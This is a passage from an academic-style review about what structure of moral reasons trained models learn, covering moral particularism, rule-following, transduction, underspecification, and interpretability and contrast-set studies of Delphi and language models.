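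A developer doesn't need to answer Kripke to predict a model's outputs, or to pick the plain rule as a standard and count how often the model departs from it. The claim that the model *follows* the plain rule and sometimes slips is stronger, and fixed parameters alone don't support it. Appealing to the parameters repeats the dispositional reply with much better information about the dispositions. Since structures with different reasons can give the same verdict in every case, even a complete record of outputs doesn't determine which reasons the model uses.

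### Whether competence requires a pattern

People learn to apply moral words to new cases, and they mostly agree on how to apply them. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith use this fact against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They begin with a judgement that changes as we learn more facts. An act seems wrong because it breaks a promise. Then we learn that it saved a life, so it seems right, until we learn that many more people died as a result and it seems wrong again.

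Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the rest of their argument. We are finite creatures who learn a word like "right" from a limited number of examples, and then apply it correctly to new cases. The best explanation, they argue, is that right acts share a non-moral pattern that we have learned to recognise. The pattern may be enormously complex, and may be disjunctive, as when every game has at least one of several properties but no single property is common to all games. If there is such a pattern, a principle could state it, and particularists deny that such principles exist.

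Tsu collects several replies. Jay Garfield objects that a pattern simple enough for us to learn should be simple enough to state, yet nobody has stated one even for "game". His objection seems weak now that image classifiers recognise thousands of kinds of object by patterns that their makers can't write down. Dancy appeals to Eleanor Rosch's experiments, in which people took longer to classify a penguin as a bird than to classify a robin as one. Rosch's explanation is that we learn what typical birds are like and need not learn any property that all birds share.

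Suppose a learner in the payment example judges each new case by which of two typical cases it matches on more features. Its typical required payment has a promise and a need but no threat, and its typical non-required payment has only a threat. The learner gets seven of the eight rows right and goes wrong only when all three features are present. No single feature is present in all the cases it counts as required, so Rosch's point holds. But its verdicts still follow a pattern, since they are exactly those given by fixed weights of +1 for the promise, +1 for the need and −1 for the threat.

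Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem right that competence requires some regularity, since under unrestricted holism a learner could only guess about new cases. But this doesn't show which regularity the learner has found, or that it is atomist, because Structure 3, in which the threat disables the other two reasons, is regular too.

In *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, Tsu objects to a different kind of rule, which lists the features to look out for. Yellow shoelaces don't normally matter morally, but they do if you promised your girlfriend you'd wear them on a date. Almost anything can matter in this way, so no finite list could include everything that might. This is a good objection to a list, but a single rule about keeping promises covers the shoelaces and anything else you could promise.

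### Seeing the pattern from inside a practice

John McDowell disagrees with Jackson, Pettit and Smith about where to find the pattern. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*, he considers thick concepts such as cruelty and piety, which seem to describe and evaluate at once. Croom explains that McDowell is arguing against philosophers who think we can split such a concept into a description and an attitude, so that someone could learn which acts it covers without sharing the evaluation. McDowell replies that, however many pious acts we list in neutral terms, there may be no neutral way to group just those acts. People who can extend the list share a way of life, including a sense of what is outrageous, what is funny and what counts as forgiveness.

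Tsu's example is an elderly man in colourful clothes who dances for his aged parents. To someone familiar with a certain Chinese tradition, this is an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch it many times, notice everything the performances have in common and still not see why they count as filial piety. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, compare reasons to tin openers. Each tin opener is a physical object, but physics has no category that contains all of them and nothing else.

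McDowell says only that there *need* not be a neutral pattern, as Tsu notes, whereas Jackson, Pettit and Smith say that there must be one. They also argue that moral words apply because of how things are, so it would be incredible if we applied the same word consistently to acts with nothing in common. Tsu replies that people use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. Whether they count as similar depends on how one measures similarity, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith don't say which measure they have in mind. The same question arises for a model, because its training determines which cases it treats as close to each other.

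Delphi would not test McDowell's claim even if it judged unseen cases as well as people do. Its parameters would then amount to a very long statement of the pattern, which a computer could apply mechanically, but its inputs are not neutral descriptions. They contain words such as "betray", "rude" and "genocide", which already group acts the way people inside the practice group them. A test would need inputs without such words and a network that had not learned from text containing them.

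*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further, arguing that to follow a rule is to take part in a practice where others can evaluate and correct what one does. A machine can therefore match the pattern of addition without following the rule. Kripke's own solution similarly bases correctness on a community's agreement instead of on any fact about one person. Barman and colleagues note that a speaker faces continuing correction, while a model at test time is measured against a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with judgements already recorded. The contrast is less sharp when developers retrain a model on users' complaints, although the model still plays no part in deciding what counts as correct. Barman and colleagues also point out that a shared practice may determine which continuation is right without explaining what ability produces it.

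### Going from old cases to new ones without a rule

The argument from competence assumes that learners first find something general and then apply it. Gilbert Harman's *Moral particularism and transduction* (2005) asks whether someone can be justified in a moral judgement without first accepting a general principle, even tacitly. He thinks they can, because statistical learning theory describes a direct kind of inference, called transduction, which can work better than generalising first. He says it is a difficult empirical question whether people reason this way.

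In transduction, the learner takes into account which new, unlabelled cases have come up. Suppose you have promised to help several people, and the promises differ only in how long they would take to keep. You know that a one-hour promise is binding and a ten-hour promise isn't, and you assume there is a cut-off somewhere in between. A learner that generalises before seeing the new cases might put the cut-off halfway, at five and a half hours, so a six-hour promise would not be binding. Now suppose the promises to assess take two, three, four, five, six and nine hours. A transductive learner might put the cut-off in the widest gap between neighbouring cases, which is between six and nine hours, so the six-hour promise would be binding.

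If the six-hour promise had come up alone, the widest gap would have been between one hour and six, and the promise would not have been binding. The same promise gets different verdicts depending on what else is in the batch, so a system that worked this way would have no single verdict function over individual cases. Whether you must keep a promise surely can't depend on which other promises someone happens to be assessing, although this can be a reasonable way to estimate an unknown cut-off, because the other cases may be evidence about where it lies.

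Dancy has suggested that neural networks could help explain how we learn right from wrong without using principles. Paul Thagard cites them as an example of moving from case to case without a rule in between. Harman and Kulkarni disagree, because a fixed network applies the same function to each new case regardless of the other cases. They say the same of methods that classify a case by its nearest stored example. "Rule" here means only a function from inputs to outputs, so a particularist could accept their point and still deny that the network contains any principle. A language model with a batch of unlabelled cases in its prompt might do something closer to transduction, since the other cases can affect its verdict on each one.

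Transduction requires less than generalisation, because the learner needs a verdict only on the cases at hand. But Goodman's puzzle still applies. The learner finds the widest gap by measuring promises in hours, and a different measure could put the gap elsewhere. The capped rule also fits all the old labels but gives a different verdict on the new promise of 6,000 pounds, so the learner needs some ground for preferring one verdict to the other.

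### Naturalness and shared dispositions

David Lewis offered one such ground in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things sharing them really resemble each other. Green is more natural than grue, whatever words we use. Lewis also applied the idea to meaning. If two interpretations fit someone's use of a word equally well, the more natural one is the better candidate for what that person means, so "plus" means addition.

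Naturalness counts against the capped rule, whose cut-off at 5,000 pounds corresponds to no moral difference. It gives less help in deciding whether a threat outweighs a promise or disables it, since both structures use the same three ordinary features. Naturalness is also hard to measure. Lewis thought that the longer a property's definition in terms of the most basic properties, the less natural the property is. A definition of "threat" in terms of physics would be extremely long. If properties are instead defined in terms of the characters in a sentence, "contains the word *gun*" is far simpler than "describes a threat". A learner biased towards properties that are simple to define from its inputs might therefore rely on superficial cues.

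Goodman's own solution may suit language models better. He thought we should generalise with "green" rather than "grue" because people have a long record of making predictions with "green", which he called *entrenchment*. Human text contains that record, with many sentences about promises and threats and almost none that treat 5,000 pounds as the point where the duty to keep a promise reverses. A model trained on such text could acquire a preference for entrenched properties without access to Lewis's natural ones. But the words for outweighing and disabling considerations are both well entrenched, so this preference would not decide between them either.

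Shared human dispositions could also favor one rule over others that fit the same verdicts. Most people who learn to add continue in the same way without further instruction, and people who learn about promises may likewise agree on new cases because they have similar needs and react similarly to betrayal. A model trained on their text learns from what these dispositions led people to write, so it could match their verdicts on familiar cases without sharing the reactions behind them. Experiments are needed to establish how far the match extends. It is probably least reliable for cases that people have rarely discussed, where rival rules are also most likely to give different verdicts.

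## What trained models have been found to learn

When people supply the verdicts, nobody can be sure which structure of reasons produced them, so nobody can check whether a learner has recovered it. Alcaraz and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the structure themselves.

### Learning weights when the structure is known

The artificial cases described earlier were smaller samples drawn from a large random graph of reasons, disablers and modifiers, each with a weight between 0 and 5. Each case had five options, and a formula based on the weights determined which were permissible.

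The learner, which had access to the verdicts but not the weights, was a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It started with ten candidate lists of weights, with every weight set to 2.5. In each round it favoured the lists that got more training cases right, made new lists by joining the first part of one to the last part of another, and changed a few weights at random. After 100 rounds it returned the best list it had found.

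The researchers compared the four formulas for modifiers. The additive formula adds the weights of amplifiers to the reason's weight and subtracts those of attenuators. The multiplicative formula multiplies the reason's weight by 1 + a for each amplifier of weight a, and divides it by 1 + a for each attenuator of weight a. Two mixed formulas add up the modifiers first and multiply or divide afterwards. In the main comparison, one formula generated the verdicts and the learner assumed either the same formula or a different one. These are the percentages of new cases the learner got right with 50 considerations, averaged over 20 runs.

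| Formula the learner assumed | Additive data | Multiplicative data | Mixed 1 data | Mixed 2 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3 | 94.5 | 95.4 | 94.9 |
| Multiplicative | 93.3 | 92.1 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| Mixed 1 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| Mixed 2 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 94.6 |

The researchers had expected each formula to do best on its own data, but the learner with the right formula scored lowest in every column. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so they may be due to chance. Still, choosing the formula by accuracy would have meant choosing a wrong one all four times.

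Alcaraz and colleagues call this good news because people who build a tool for moral learning need not worry much about which formula to use. They do suspect that the additive formula is a poor choice. The result is a problem for anyone who wants to infer the formula from the verdicts.

The formula may matter so little because a learner with the wrong one can often make up for it by choosing different weights. Suppose a reason has a weight of 3, and each of two attenuators cuts it to 2 when the other is absent. The additive formula gives this result if each attenuator weighs 1, since 3 − 1 = 2. The other formulas give it if each weighs 0.5, since 3 / 1.5 = 2. With these weights, the formulas differ only when both attenuators are present. The reason then weighs 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 on the additive formula, 3 / (1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 1.33 on the multiplicative one and 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5 on the mixed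 ones. This changes the verdict only if the reasons on the other side weigh between 1 and 1.5.

The learner also coped surprisingly well with bad data. In one test, the researchers gave each training case a 40% chance of receiving random verdicts instead of the correct ones. Accuracy on new cases still stayed between 90.6% and 94.7%, depending on the formula. They suspected that the graph was doing much of the work, so they tried skipping the training and giving every consideration a weight of 2.5. This got 62.0% of cases right with the additive formula, 69.1% with the multiplicative one and about 72.5% with each of the mixed ones. Learning the weights therefore added between 22 and 28 percentage points. (The paper puts the gain at 30 to 40 points, which its own tables don't seem to support.)

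The learner received the graph as an input, so the experiment did not show whether verdicts can reveal the structure as well as the weights. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest that experts such as professional ethicists could supply the graph. A follow-up experiment could give the learner a wrong graph, for instance one where a threat outweighs a promise instead of disabling it, and test whether its accuracy falls, though it would not fall in the payment example.

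### A small network's similarity space

Neural networks can learn without anyone drawing such a graph for them. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained small networks to classify cases of killing and of letting someone die, and looked at how they organised the cases internally. These networks turn each case into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space. Cases that a network treats alike lie close together.

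Guarini argues that a thoroughly holistic reading of such a network has problems. He describes its similarity space using contributory standards, the counterpart of contributory reasons. If adding self-defence to a case always moved its point towards the region of acceptable acts, though sometimes not far enough to reach it, it would be natural to say that self-defence counted in favour of the act each time. Guarini places reasons on a spectrum from atomism to holism by how "nonlocal" they are, or roughly how much a feature's contribution depends on the rest of the case. He thinks contributory standards can also describe forms of nonlocality short of full holism.

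This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find reasons inside a network. But if a network is trained on a narrow range of cases, with few features that disable or reverse others, little in its training pushes it to become holistic. Another network could also give the same verdicts but arrange the cases differently.

### Asking Delphi about principles

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) tried to find out which principles a much larger model, Delphi, had learned. They reasoned that it must have learned some if it could generalise to new situations. They had access only to the public demo, so they adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. To reduce the effect of wording, they rephrased many of the statements several times and averaged the results.

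Delphi's outputs gave more weight to individual autonomy than to religious purity and community, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty and authority. They agreed with every item about treating everyone's welfare as equally important, but with none that justified harming someone for the greater good. Fraser and colleagues note that this pattern resembles the outlook of young, liberal, well-educated Westerners, who seem to have supplied most of the labels.

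The researchers used this profile to predict Delphi's verdicts on concrete cases, with mixed success. Since it had rejected harming one person to help others, they expected it to reject diverting a runaway streetcar from five workers towards one, but its output was "It's ok." Its output was "It's not ok" for pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the streetcar, and it also rejected the sacrifice in eight further dilemmas. They also expected it to accept disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating its dead dog, but it classed all five examples as wrong. It also classed 11 of 16 merely odd acts as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

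Different structures could produce the same two streetcar verdicts. The model may treat using someone's body as a weightier consideration than redirecting a danger. Fraser and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that "push him" sounds more violent than "pull the switch".

Agreeing with a principle is different from applying it. Someone can sincerely deny that loyalty matters much and still be swayed by it when a friend is in trouble. The questionnaire items were also unlike the everyday acts that dominate Delphi's training data, which may be why some of its outputs conflict. On the 0 to 10 scale that Fraser and colleagues used, Delphi scored 10 for the claim that an act can never be wrong if it accords with the scriptures, but only 3.5 for the same claim about religious tradition. They conclude that Delphi had learned a surprisingly consistent ethical framework, with some exceptions.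 That seems a fair summary of its questionnaire answers, but a less fair one of what determines its verdicts.

### Equally accurate models that differ

Delphi was a single model, and a second one trained on the same labels might have given different answers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how much models trained on the same data can differ. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The model it returns can depend on the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values.

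To test this on language, they pretrained the model BERT five times with different seeds, then trained each of the five versions 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then tested them on sentences where the pronoun could refer to someone identified by profession, such as a doctor, and the rest of the sentence made the answer clear. They measured how much the pronoun's gender affected each model's output, and how closely this effect correlated with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 in one model to 0.51 in another. It was almost unrelated to accuracy on the ordinary test, so that accuracy could not be used to identify the models that relied more on gender.

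D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a better-known problem, where taking a shortcut improves a model's score on data like its training data. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and a model can learn to look for the ink. A model that ignored the ink would score worse on such images. When a procedure is underspecified, avoiding the shortcut doesn't lower the score, but nothing in training favours avoiding it. A developer can therefore get a better model without giving up accuracy, but collecting more data of the same kind may not help.

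These models are old, and their task had nothing to do with ethics, but a developer of a moral classifier could face the same problem. For example, models trained on seven of the eight payment cases could disagree on the eighth only because their random seeds differed. D'Amour and colleagues use the term "stress tests" for tests designed to probe such cases.

### Which features drive newer models' verdicts

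*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models predict a user's choices from the user's values or from superficial features. A model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices that a fictional user has made between two AI agents, and in these choices a value always goes together with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose an agent that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is just and writes informally, so the examples don't show whether the user cares about the value or the style. The test question swaps the styles and asks the model which agent the user will choose. Six of the eleven values come from Ross's list of duties.

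Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, and no model reached 50%. Going from 5 examples to 40 made almost no difference, as we should expect, because another example with the same pairing provides no evidence about which feature the user cared about. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 25%, apparently because they often mentioned the superficial features in their written reasoning. Explicitly telling them to go by the underlying value raised the figure only to 33%.

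The examples fit both hypotheses, so the other 70% of predictions weren't necessarily mistakes. The test measures the models' inductive bias, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. People who checked the items predicted the choice that matched the value 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred, so this isn't a human score on the same task. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are no longer current, and they learned from examples in a prompt rather than through further training. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will learn the morally significant feature when the labels fit a superficial one equally well.

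Other researchers alter a case and observe how the verdict changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) uses 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the kidnappers' leader. The researchers spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the agent, such as family. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested shifted towards breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

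When 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas, their verdicts shifted in the same direction as the models' did, but for somewhat different reasons. People responded most when the victims were close to them (12 points) and least to the benefits (8 points), whereas most of the models responded most to the benefits. Agreement on the original dilemmas also did not reliably predict similar shifts when the dilemmas were changed. GPT-4o-mini matched people on 65% of the originals and OpenHermes, a small open model, on only 35%, yet OpenHermes followed people's shifts more closely for two of the three kinds of change. With only 20 dilemmas these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that two judges can agree on familiar cases while responding to different features of them.

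The shifts show that family ties affect the models' verdicts, but not how. The tie could be a separate reason to save the hostages, or it could amplify the existing reason. Tucker had to choose between the same two explanations when he considered a man who can save either his wife or two strangers.

Average effects can hide features that matter. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars that vary nine factors, such as the age and number of the people at risk. It calculates how much changing each factor affects a model's choices on average. Sauter and Schirmer's average shifts are the same kind of measure. But a feature that counts for an act in half of the cases, and equally strongly against it in the other half, has an average effect of zero, just like a feature that never matters. If half of the test cases took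 place in the bluffing game, for instance, lying would appear irrelevant. Researchers who want to detect holism therefore need to report a feature's effect separately for different combinations of the other features.

Details that shouldn't matter in any context can still sway a moral verdict. Psychologists have found that the smell of cinnamon rolls or the level of background noise can influence people's moral judgements. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tests for similar effects in models by adding irrelevant details to prompts, and reports new biases in their moral reasoning. Such results count against the simple view that a model has learned only the reasons its annotators had.

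Most test cases contain few such distractions. According to *Discerning What Matters* (2025), people who write test cases tend to leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" or "save" that flag what is at stake. A model that does well on these cases could still be bad at noticing the reasons in a messy real situation. The cases also give the model part of the structure of reasons, though much less of it than Alcaraz and colleagues gave their learner.

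### Looking inside a network

So far, nearly all the evidence has come from models' outputs. Researchers who have a network's parameters can also study its internal activity. One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a feature of the case from that activity, such as whether the case contains a threat. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it to reach a verdict. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

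Interventions of this kind can in principle distinguish structures that give the same verdict in every case. Suppose a network trained on the payment example has a component that carries the promise's contribution to the total. We run the network on a case with only a promise, then on a case with both a promise and a threat. During the second run, we replace the component's activity with its activity from the first run.

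If the threat outweighs the promise, the promise contributes +2 in both cases, so the replacement leaves the total at 2 − 4 = −2, and paying is still not required. If the threat disables the promise and has no weight of its own, the promise contributes +2 in the first case and 0 in the second. The replacement then raises the total from 0 to +2, and the output changes to "required". Finding such a component is hard, and a real network may not have one.

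Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, used this copying technique on 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They studied how attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier words, affect the way a model completes a phrase such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". In each model, they picked the ten heads whose effects differed most between moral and neutral prompts, then tested them on new phrases, some about morality and others about prudence, manners, taste or evidence.

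The heads accounted for the same share of the total effect whether a phrase was moral or involved another kind of norm, so they were not specific to morality. When the prompts did not contain the word "morally", their share was about a tenth smaller for moral phrases. But the models did rely on these heads. In 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random.

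In the same experiments, Liga and colleagues asked the models what kind of matter a phrase raised, and the models gave the highest probability to the right category 81% to 92% of the time. The researchers then removed the internal direction associated with moral words in eight models. In seven of them, the preference for the better act in moral pairs fell by only 2% to 11%. So the models could distinguish moral matters from others, but this information made little difference to their verdicts.

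Labels for internal features can also mislead. Liga and colleagues found features that could be labeled moral because they distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. In one small model, such features were mostly detecting the word "morally" at the end of the moral prompts. Changing that word to "typically" cut the features' average activity from 0.150 to 0.007.

These findings don't show whether a model treats one consideration as outweighing another or disabling it. Each phrase pair varied only one consideration, and a test for disablers would need cases that combine several. Models whose training is known in detail would also help, because researchers could compare what they find with the structure behind the labels.

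### Several explanations for one network

Even with extensive access to a network's internals, more than one explanation of how it works may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is true. The verdict "wrong" follows this pattern in the bluffing game. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for the researchers to search its parts systematically.

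There are several ways to compute this function. One is to check for a lie outside the game, check for a truth inside the game, and classify the act as wrong if either check succeeds. Another is to check whether at least one of the features "lie" and "game" is present, check whether both are, and classify the act as wrong if only the first check succeeds. Both methods reach the same verdicts through different intermediate steps.

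Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could compute the function perfectly on their own. They found 85, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. They then started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. To count as a perfect match, a place had to behave as the algorithm predicted even when the researchers replaced its activity with activity from another input. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

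As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. That gives some hope for language models, which have to do many things with the same parameters. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It is unclear how far any of these results apply to language models.

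Interventions still rule out many candidate explanations. In the payment example, the copying test would rule out either outweighing or disabling if someone had found the component that carries the promise's contribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, accepts that such interventions provide stronger evidence for an explanation than observation alone. Many of the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted also differ only in where the network carries out a step, and the 159 matches involved just two algorithms. A developer who wants to know whether threats disable promises may not care which units carry out a step, but it is a more serious problem that both algorithms passed.

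Choosing the simplest of the remaining explanations may not narrow them to one. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers select for both accuracy and small size. In one of its examples, the two smallest explanations are mirror images of each other, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

An intervention also depends on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose them, and gives the example of copying activity between runs. This method assumes that the components under study account for every route by which the input affects the output, and that the copying doesn't activate a normally inactive route. If the copying did activate one, a network in which the threat outweighs the promise could give the result we would expect from a network in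 which the threat disables the promise.

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends partly on what the explanation is for. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) draws on a philosophical view that explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it, and so answering questions about what would happen if things were different. By this standard, a developer who wants a model to judge people who make threats less harshly needs an explanation that correctly predicts the effects of that change, and several explanations may do so equally well. Someone who has to tell the man why he isn't getting his 50 pounds needs to know whether the promise counted for anything, and explanations that predict the same effects may still differ on that.

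## Whether contrasting cases narrow the choice

Looking inside a network takes a lot of work and requires access to its parameters. An easier way to find out which features matter is to see whether the verdict changes across a minimal pair, two cases that differ in only one feature. For example, a model that relied only on the mention of money would give the same verdict on a promise whether or not there was a threat.

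But a minimal pair is evidence about a feature's effect in only one setting. The payment table contains 12 minimal pairs, four for each feature, and the verdict changes in only five of them. Adding a promise changes the verdict when no other feature is present. It doesn't change the verdict if the man needs the money, because you must pay him anyway, or if he has threatened you, whether or not he needs the money. Someone who saw only the three pairs where the promise makes no difference might conclude that promises don't matter.

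### Contrast sets and edited training data

Researchers use small edits to examples both to test language models and to train them. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that dataset builders slightly alter some of their test items, usually so that the right answer changes. An item and its altered versions form a contrast set. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets the original and every altered version right.

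"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" describes contrast sets made by slightly altering test items from ten existing datasets, none of them about ethics. The researchers tested a strong model of the time on each dataset, and every model did worse on the altered items, by 5 to 26 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, and the model answered every item correctly in only 59.0% of the contrast sets. The altered items were not much harder for people, as the researchers' own scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets where they tested themselves.

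Contrasting sentences can reveal errors that ordinary tests miss. In "they demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs with "talks", but in "they demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs with "demanded". A program that analyses grammar got both versions right for only 17.3% of such pairs. It seemed to favour one of the two words regardless of the rest of the phrase. A moral classifier could similarly give the same verdict whenever it encounters "broke a promise", regardless of the circumstances.

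Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model's verdicts are wrong near the original item, but a pass doesn't show that they are right, because nobody can label every possible variation.

The near-identical scenarios in ETHICS are contrasting items too. For several parts of the dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues required neighbouring scenarios to have a small Damerau–Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. In one pair, a woman who got too much change from a clerk "knowingly left" in one scenario and "instantly returned it" in the other. Because the distance only counts character changes, a small edit can change several morally relevant features at once. Here it changes what she does with the money, how quickly she acts, and whether the text mentions that she knew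 about the mistake.

Contrasting items can also be training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowdworkers rewrite film reviews to turn negative reviews positive and positive ones negative. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. A linear classifier trained on 3,400 ordinary reviews correctly classified 85% of new ordinary reviews but only 54% of rewritten ones. When trained on 1,700 ordinary reviews and their 1,700 rewritten versions, it correctly classified 84% of new ordinary reviews and 87% of rewritten ones.

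The rewritten reviews helped because they separated opinions from things that only accompany them. Classifiers trained only on ordinary reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. The workers had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data each word appeared equally often with both labels and no longer helped predict the label. This also helps a moral classifier. If annotators change "he asked for the money" to "he threatened me for the money" and leave the rest alone, the model can't attribute the new verdict to the man's name.

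But an edit shows only one way to change a label. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers, whose edits overlapped in only about a quarter of the places that either one altered. So most reviews probably contained several features that could have decided the label, and each rewritten version highlighted some of them over others.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that training on edited examples can hurt a model's performance. Their models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and they grouped the edits by type, such as inserting words or adding a negation. Models trained on insertions were 79.3% accurate on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for models trained on the same number of ordinary examples. On edits involving negation, they were only 55.0% accurate, compared with 69.3% for the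 models trained on ordinary examples. They had learned from the edited data to rely on the features that the editors changed and to neglect others that mattered just as much.

The same thing can happen in the payment example. Suppose annotators take the three cases in which paying is required and add a threat to each. The resulting six cases include every pair in which a threat changes the verdict, but they also fit the rule "pay unless he threatened you", which leaves out promises and need. A model that learned this rule would get seven of the eight rows right, but it would wrongly require you to pay a man who has no claim on you.

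Joshi and He recommend more varied edits, and in their experiments models trained on more types of edit did better on unfamiliar data. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely, and in some settings the rewrites were better training data than people's minimal edits. So although strictly minimal pairs are best for finding out what one feature does, looser or more varied edits can be better for teaching a model about all of them.

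### Adding context until the verdict changes

Moral datasets often add circumstances to an act instead of editing its description. Lying to a friend is normally wrong, but perhaps not if the lie protects the friend's life. Researchers call such judgements defeasible, meaning that new information can strengthen or overturn them.

*What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents the largest collection of this kind, with 578,000 contexts for 115,000 everyday acts. For example, setting a fire becomes more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable "to get revenge". The researchers had GPT-3 write contexts and trained a much smaller model on the better ones. That model then wrote more contexts, a classifier trained on human ratings removed the poor ones, and the researchers retrained the model on the rest. People who checked a sample of the final contexts judged 85.9%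 of them valid. Each context also comes with a short written rationale.

The labels record whether a context makes an act more or less acceptable, without giving an overall verdict. They can therefore capture shifts that a verdict would miss, because a context can make an act worse without making it wrong. They don't record how large the shift is or what happens when two contexts occur together. A few contexts do combine circumstances, such as "when you're camping in a field of dry grass", but a single label for the combination doesn't show what each circumstance contributed.

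*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system trained to ask for the missing context. If someone says they offered a person a cup of coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?", because the verdict could depend on whether the person was a colleague or a toddler, while few answers about the time would affect it. The researchers collected about 33,000 questions from crowdworkers, trained a model to produce similar ones, and then improved it by trial and error. For each question, a second model generated one answer that should support the default judgement and one that should weaken it. Delphi judged the act with each answer added, and the further apart its two sets of probabilities were, the higher the reward for the question.

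Crowdworkers then tried to think of answers to the questions. For 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, they could think of one answer that would support their judgement and another that would reverse it, compared with 34% of the questions the model asked before the trial-and-error stage.

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) used a more controlled design from moral psychology. They assembled 148 short cases about three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and no jumping into a camp's pool with a big splash. They chose few rules so that they could systematically vary the circumstances of each. In the property cases, a stranger asks a man called Hank to do something to his neighbour's house, from painting the mailbox blue to breaking all the windows. The stranger either offers Hank between 100 and a million dollars or threatens to kill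 Hank's son.

Because the offer and the damage vary separately, we can check whether the size of the offer matters equally for every kind of damage, which we can't do with collections of isolated contexts. The researchers also report how many people accepted each exception. Only 3% thought Hank could break the windows for 100 dollars, while 87% thought he could paint over a mural to save his son.

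More recent studies, such as those by Ashkinaze and colleagues and by Sauter and Schirmer, mostly vary cases to test models rather than to train them. They test for a feature's influence, but different structures of reasons can give a feature the same influence.

### Why all twelve pairs are not enough

A developer who has all eight labels for the payment example already has both verdicts for each of its 12 minimal pairs. Structures 1 (the threat outweighs the promise and the need), 3 (it disables both) and 4 (it disables both and also counts slightly against paying) fit all of these verdicts. No pairs are left to ask about, so to tell these structures apart the developer has to ask for finer verdicts or add features.

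Finer verdicts would separate optional acts, whose total is exactly zero, from wrong ones. If people label as wrong all four cases that involve a threat, those labels rule out structure 3 but not structure 4.

If people instead label those four cases optional, structure 3 fits the labels but no set of fixed weights does. The case with only a threat is optional, so a fixed weight for the threat would have to be zero. A promise with a threat would then total +2, and paying would be required, which contradicts the labels.

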